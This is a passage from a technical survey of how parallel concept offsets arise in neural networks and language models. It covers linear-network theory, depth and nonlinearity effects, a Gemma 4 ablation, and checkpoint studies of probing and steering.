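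The concept has p = 1 and the interaction has p = 1/16, so the concept initially grows 16 times as fast. When the concept is already large and the interaction is still close to its starting value, the offsets are nearly parallel. The interaction then catches up, and the cosine between the offsets falls.

Yang and colleagues prove that this overshoot occurs whenever νₓν_y is below 1 and the starting cosine is below the final one. The size of the overshoot depends on the initial weights. If both vectors in the example started with squared lengths a thousand times smaller, the concept would appear about 3.5 time units later and the interaction about 55 units later. A run that ended before the interaction appeared would seem to have reached perfect parallelism. With very large initial weights, the cosine barely exceeds its final value.

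They also trained image networks to recognize red and blue cubes and spheres, using targets that included an interaction between shape and colour. In a small convolutional network, the cosine for shape rose, fell, and then levelled off well below 1. In small residual networks, larger initial weights lowered the highest cosine reached during training, as the theory predicts.

### Depth and nonlinearities

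With L hidden layers instead of one, the ratio in the last hidden layer ends up at

νₓ^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1))

Adding layers thus moves the geometry from that of the inputs towards that of the targets. Suppose the offsets have a cosine of 0 in the inputs (νₓ = 1) and 0.88 in the targets (ν_y = 0.0625). The final cosine is 0.60 with one hidden layer and 0.78 with three, and it approaches 0.88 as more are added. Depth makes offsets more parallel only if the targets are more parallel than the inputs, so it has no effect when, for example, both ratios are 0.25.

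The cosine changes gradually across the layers of a deep linear network, from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer. The cosine rose from layer to layer in a residual network with eight blocks and in DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer. The context offsets in Zeng and Wang's reversal task were most parallel in the higher layers.

Yang and colleagues looked for the same trend in recordings from macaques that viewed pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals. The categories combine two concepts, natural or man-made and with or without limbs. For both concepts, the cosine between the two offsets was about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area. Probes trained in one context and tested in the other were right 60 and 66 per cent of the time in the inferior temporal cortex, and 37 and 39 per cent in V4. The scores below 50 per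 cent suggest that the V4 offsets partly point in opposite directions. The trend fits the theory, but four categories allow only one comparison of offsets per concept.

Nonlinearities can create interaction terms. For example, suppose four neurons receive the inputs s + c, s − c, −s + c and −s − c, where s and c are attributes that each equal +1 or −1. Changing s from −1 to +1 shifts the inputs by (2, 2, −2, −2) for either value of c, so the two s-offsets have a cosine of 1. After a ReLU, each neuron is active for only one of the four combinations of s and c. The s-offset becomes (2, 0, −2, 0) when c = +1 and (0, 2, 0, −2) when c = −1, so the cosine falls to 0. In a layer with infinitely many randomly weighted neurons, it falls only to about 0.47 if the two attributes are equally strong.

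Yang and colleagues study infinitely wide layers whose nonlinearity is either a leaky ReLU, which includes the ordinary ReLU, or the error function, an S-shaped curve. They prove that the nonlinearity multiplies the cosine between two offsets by a factor between 0 and 1, so it cannot make positively aligned offsets more parallel.

The activation function also affects what the network learns. With the error function, the final cosine is close to that of the linear network. With ReLU, it depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even if the targets contain no interaction, a ReLU network reaches a cosine of 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this may be one reason ReLU-like functions suit next-token prediction, where the inputs have strong structure but nobody can design clean targets.

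### Removing a nonlinearity from Gemma 4

The attenuation law suggests that concept directions would be cleaner without the nonlinearity just before the recorded activations. Yang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model with 35 layers. They replaced the nonlinear function in the last layer's feed-forward block with a linear one and left the rest of the model unchanged.

The study used 18 bilingual concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. It gave the model each word alone and took the activation at the word's last token. For each concept, it measured the mean cosine over all 3,160 pairs of offsets.

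| Measure | Original model | Without the nonlinearity | Concepts that did not get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between offsets | 0.207 | 0.242 | 18 of 18 |
| Probe accuracy on new word pairs | 0.944 | 0.953 | 17 of 18 |

The cosine rose for every concept, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the effect is modest. Even after the change, the offsets share only about a quarter of their squared length. The gain in probe accuracy is also small. Each probe was tested on 40 held-out pairs (80 words), so one word changes accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. The average gain is less than one word per concept, and the only decrease, for French to Spanish (0.850 to 0.838), is one word.

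The cosines come from raw last-layer activations, where a few large coordinates can dominate, and the change may have affected those coordinates. Altering the layer in some other way, such as halving its feed-forward output, would show whether the gain comes specifically from removing the nonlinearity. The proof also doesn't cover Gemma's activation function.

The theory behind the test describes a much simpler system than a language model, with no attention. It has two binary concepts, equally many examples of each of their four combinations, and vectors a, b and d at right angles. The output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, and the loss is squared error instead of softmax loss. The exact solutions are for linear networks, and the nonlinear results are for a single infinitely wide hidden layer.

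The formula therefore can't yet predict the final cosine for a concept like "plural" in a language model. That would require ν for the targets, but in next-token prediction the target is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and the training text shows only one word from it at a time.

### How much text a relation needs

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derive an order of learning from the next-token objective. They use a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise, and they subtract each column's mean. They treat the context vectors as free parameters and assume that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Under these assumptions, the word and context vectors line up with the main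 patterns of this table (its singular vectors) after long training.

The patterns with the largest singular values appear first. The derivation of this result replaces the usual loss with the squared error. In a small artificial data set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...", the first pattern separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. Nava and Wyart's theory of word hierarchies has the same order, from broad to narrow. This order concerns groups of words and doesn't by itself predict parallel offsets. But patterns for combinations of attributes will appear later than those for single attributes if their singular values are smaller, as in the linear network.

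Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how the amount of text affects real models. They studied factual relations, such as country to capital, using the linear map from subject to answer that Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced. To judge the map, they used it to edit the subject's activation and measured how often the model then gave another subject's answer, a success rate they call causality. For example, an edit to "Miles Davis" should make the model say he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

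They then counted how often the subject and answer of each fact occurred in the same training sequence. For the two OLMo models, they reconstructed the training batches so they could count separately for eight checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens.

The average co-occurrence count of a relation correlated with causality at 0.82. The frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or of the answers alone (0.59) was less informative. Average causality exceeded 0.9 above these counts:

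| Model | Average co-occurrences per fact |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

The co-occurrence threshold at which a relation became linear was about the same at every stage of training. Common relations were therefore already linear at the first checkpoint, while rarer ones became linear later or not at all. For example, if the subject and object of a relation's facts co-occur 50,000 times on average in 2 trillion tokens, and these co-occurrences are spread evenly, the relation passes the threshold of 1,000 after 40 billion tokens.

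A linear map can form before or after the model learns the facts. For foods and their countries of origin, Merullo and colleagues found a causality of 65 per cent at a point in training when the model answered only 42 per cent of the questions correctly. For stars and their constellations, OLMo-7B answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, but causality was only 44 per cent. These pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls such facts in a way that one linear map doesn't capture.

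These are correlations across a couple of dozen relations. Frequent relations may also be simpler, and the researchers did not test the thresholds by changing the training data. The thresholds are the best available evidence on when relations become linear, but a relation can be linear without parallel offsets, so they don't show when the parallelism measured by the parallelism score appears.

### Concept directions across checkpoints

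Other checkpoint studies find gradual growth or a sudden change, depending on what they measure. She, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to tracking concept offsets in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* They used checkpoints of Crystal, an open model from the LLM360 project, and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue so that it would respond to prompts. For each of six emotions, they computed the offsets between pairs of contrasting prompts and took the first principal component as the emotion's direction.

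For anger, this direction was little more than noise before 48 per cent of pretraining. After 68 per cent, it matched the activations of new prompts well in the higher layers, and in more layers as training continued. The share of variance in the first principal component also grew over time, as it would if the offsets were becoming more parallel, but a few coordinates with growing variance could have the same effect.

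Steering changed more abruptly. Adding the anger direction had no noticeable effect on the model's answers until about 68 per cent of pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and remained harder to control. The model could write angry text when asked well before steering worked.

The sharp rise may partly come from the method. She and colleagues multiplied every direction by 40 and added it in the top ten layers, so a vector slightly too weak for the activations at one checkpoint might have been strong enough at the next. The direction itself also changed abruptly from one checkpoint to the next around the time steering began to work, so a direction extracted earlier in training would not be a good substitute for the later one.

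Activations can also contain information before the model's output reflects it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding vectors of Pythia and OLMo-2 models at 32 checkpoints. In Pythia, these vectors reorganized between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, and broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, became decodable from them during this period. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B scored "is" higher than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Combining the activation for this phrase from step 1,000 with the final model's unembedding vectors made "are" score higher. Linear probes could also decode whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output showed it.

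In small models, He and colleagues found that raising the learning rate for only the unembedding vectors made those vectors develop earlier and closed this gap sooner. The point in training at which a concept appears therefore depends on whether one looks at the activations, the unembedding vectors or the model's answers.

Offsets between word embeddings could become parallel long before the embeddings stop changing. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared word embeddings in Pythia and OLMo 3 checkpoints with the same words' embeddings in the final model. The similarity was flat at first, then rose suddenly and levelled off. In Pythia, the rise began well after 1 billion tokens, although the models had started to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", by about 100 million. The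 paper concludes that models learn word forms before meanings. The rise doesn't show when offsets became parallel, because rotating all the embeddings together would change their similarity to the final model but not the cosine between any two offsets.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tracks cosines and the transfer of vectors between contexts at ten OLMo-2-7B checkpoints, from 5 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens. The vectors represent order of mention, which resembles the order code in binding. Early in pretraining, the model's representations of questions about a person shifted from being organized by name to being organized by the order in which the text introduced the people. This happened before the model could use the order to find the right fact. The distribution of this structure across layers settled last.

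Language models may learn narrow features before general ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that detectors for particular words and word endings in Pythia and OLMo faded as detectors for more abstract grammatical patterns emerged. For example, one feature in the early checkpoints of Pythia-1B responded to plural nouns for art-related professions. A model with many such features and no general one would have a different plural offset for each kind of noun. This order would be the reverse of the linear network's, which learns the general direction first and the interactions later. The linear network never goes through a stage of learning about individual words, so it may not describe the start of language model training.

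Broader measures, such as intrinsic dimension, also change during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found three phases, consistent across layers, in how the variance of activations is spread over directions. This spread doesn't show whether offsets are parallel. Zeng and Wang measured parallelism in their fine-tuning experiment, but only before and after training.

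No checkpoint study described here reports a decline in parallelism like the one in the linear network, but these studies could have missed one because none tracks the parallelism score of ordinary concepts such as plural, gender or language across checkpoints. The OLMo and Pythia checkpoints are public, so this could be tested without new training by computing each concept's score at every checkpoint, comparing it with the score for shuffled pairs, and checking whether it peaks before the end of training. If the linear network is a good guide, the decline should be largest for concepts with strong interactions in both the text the model reads and the words it has to predict.
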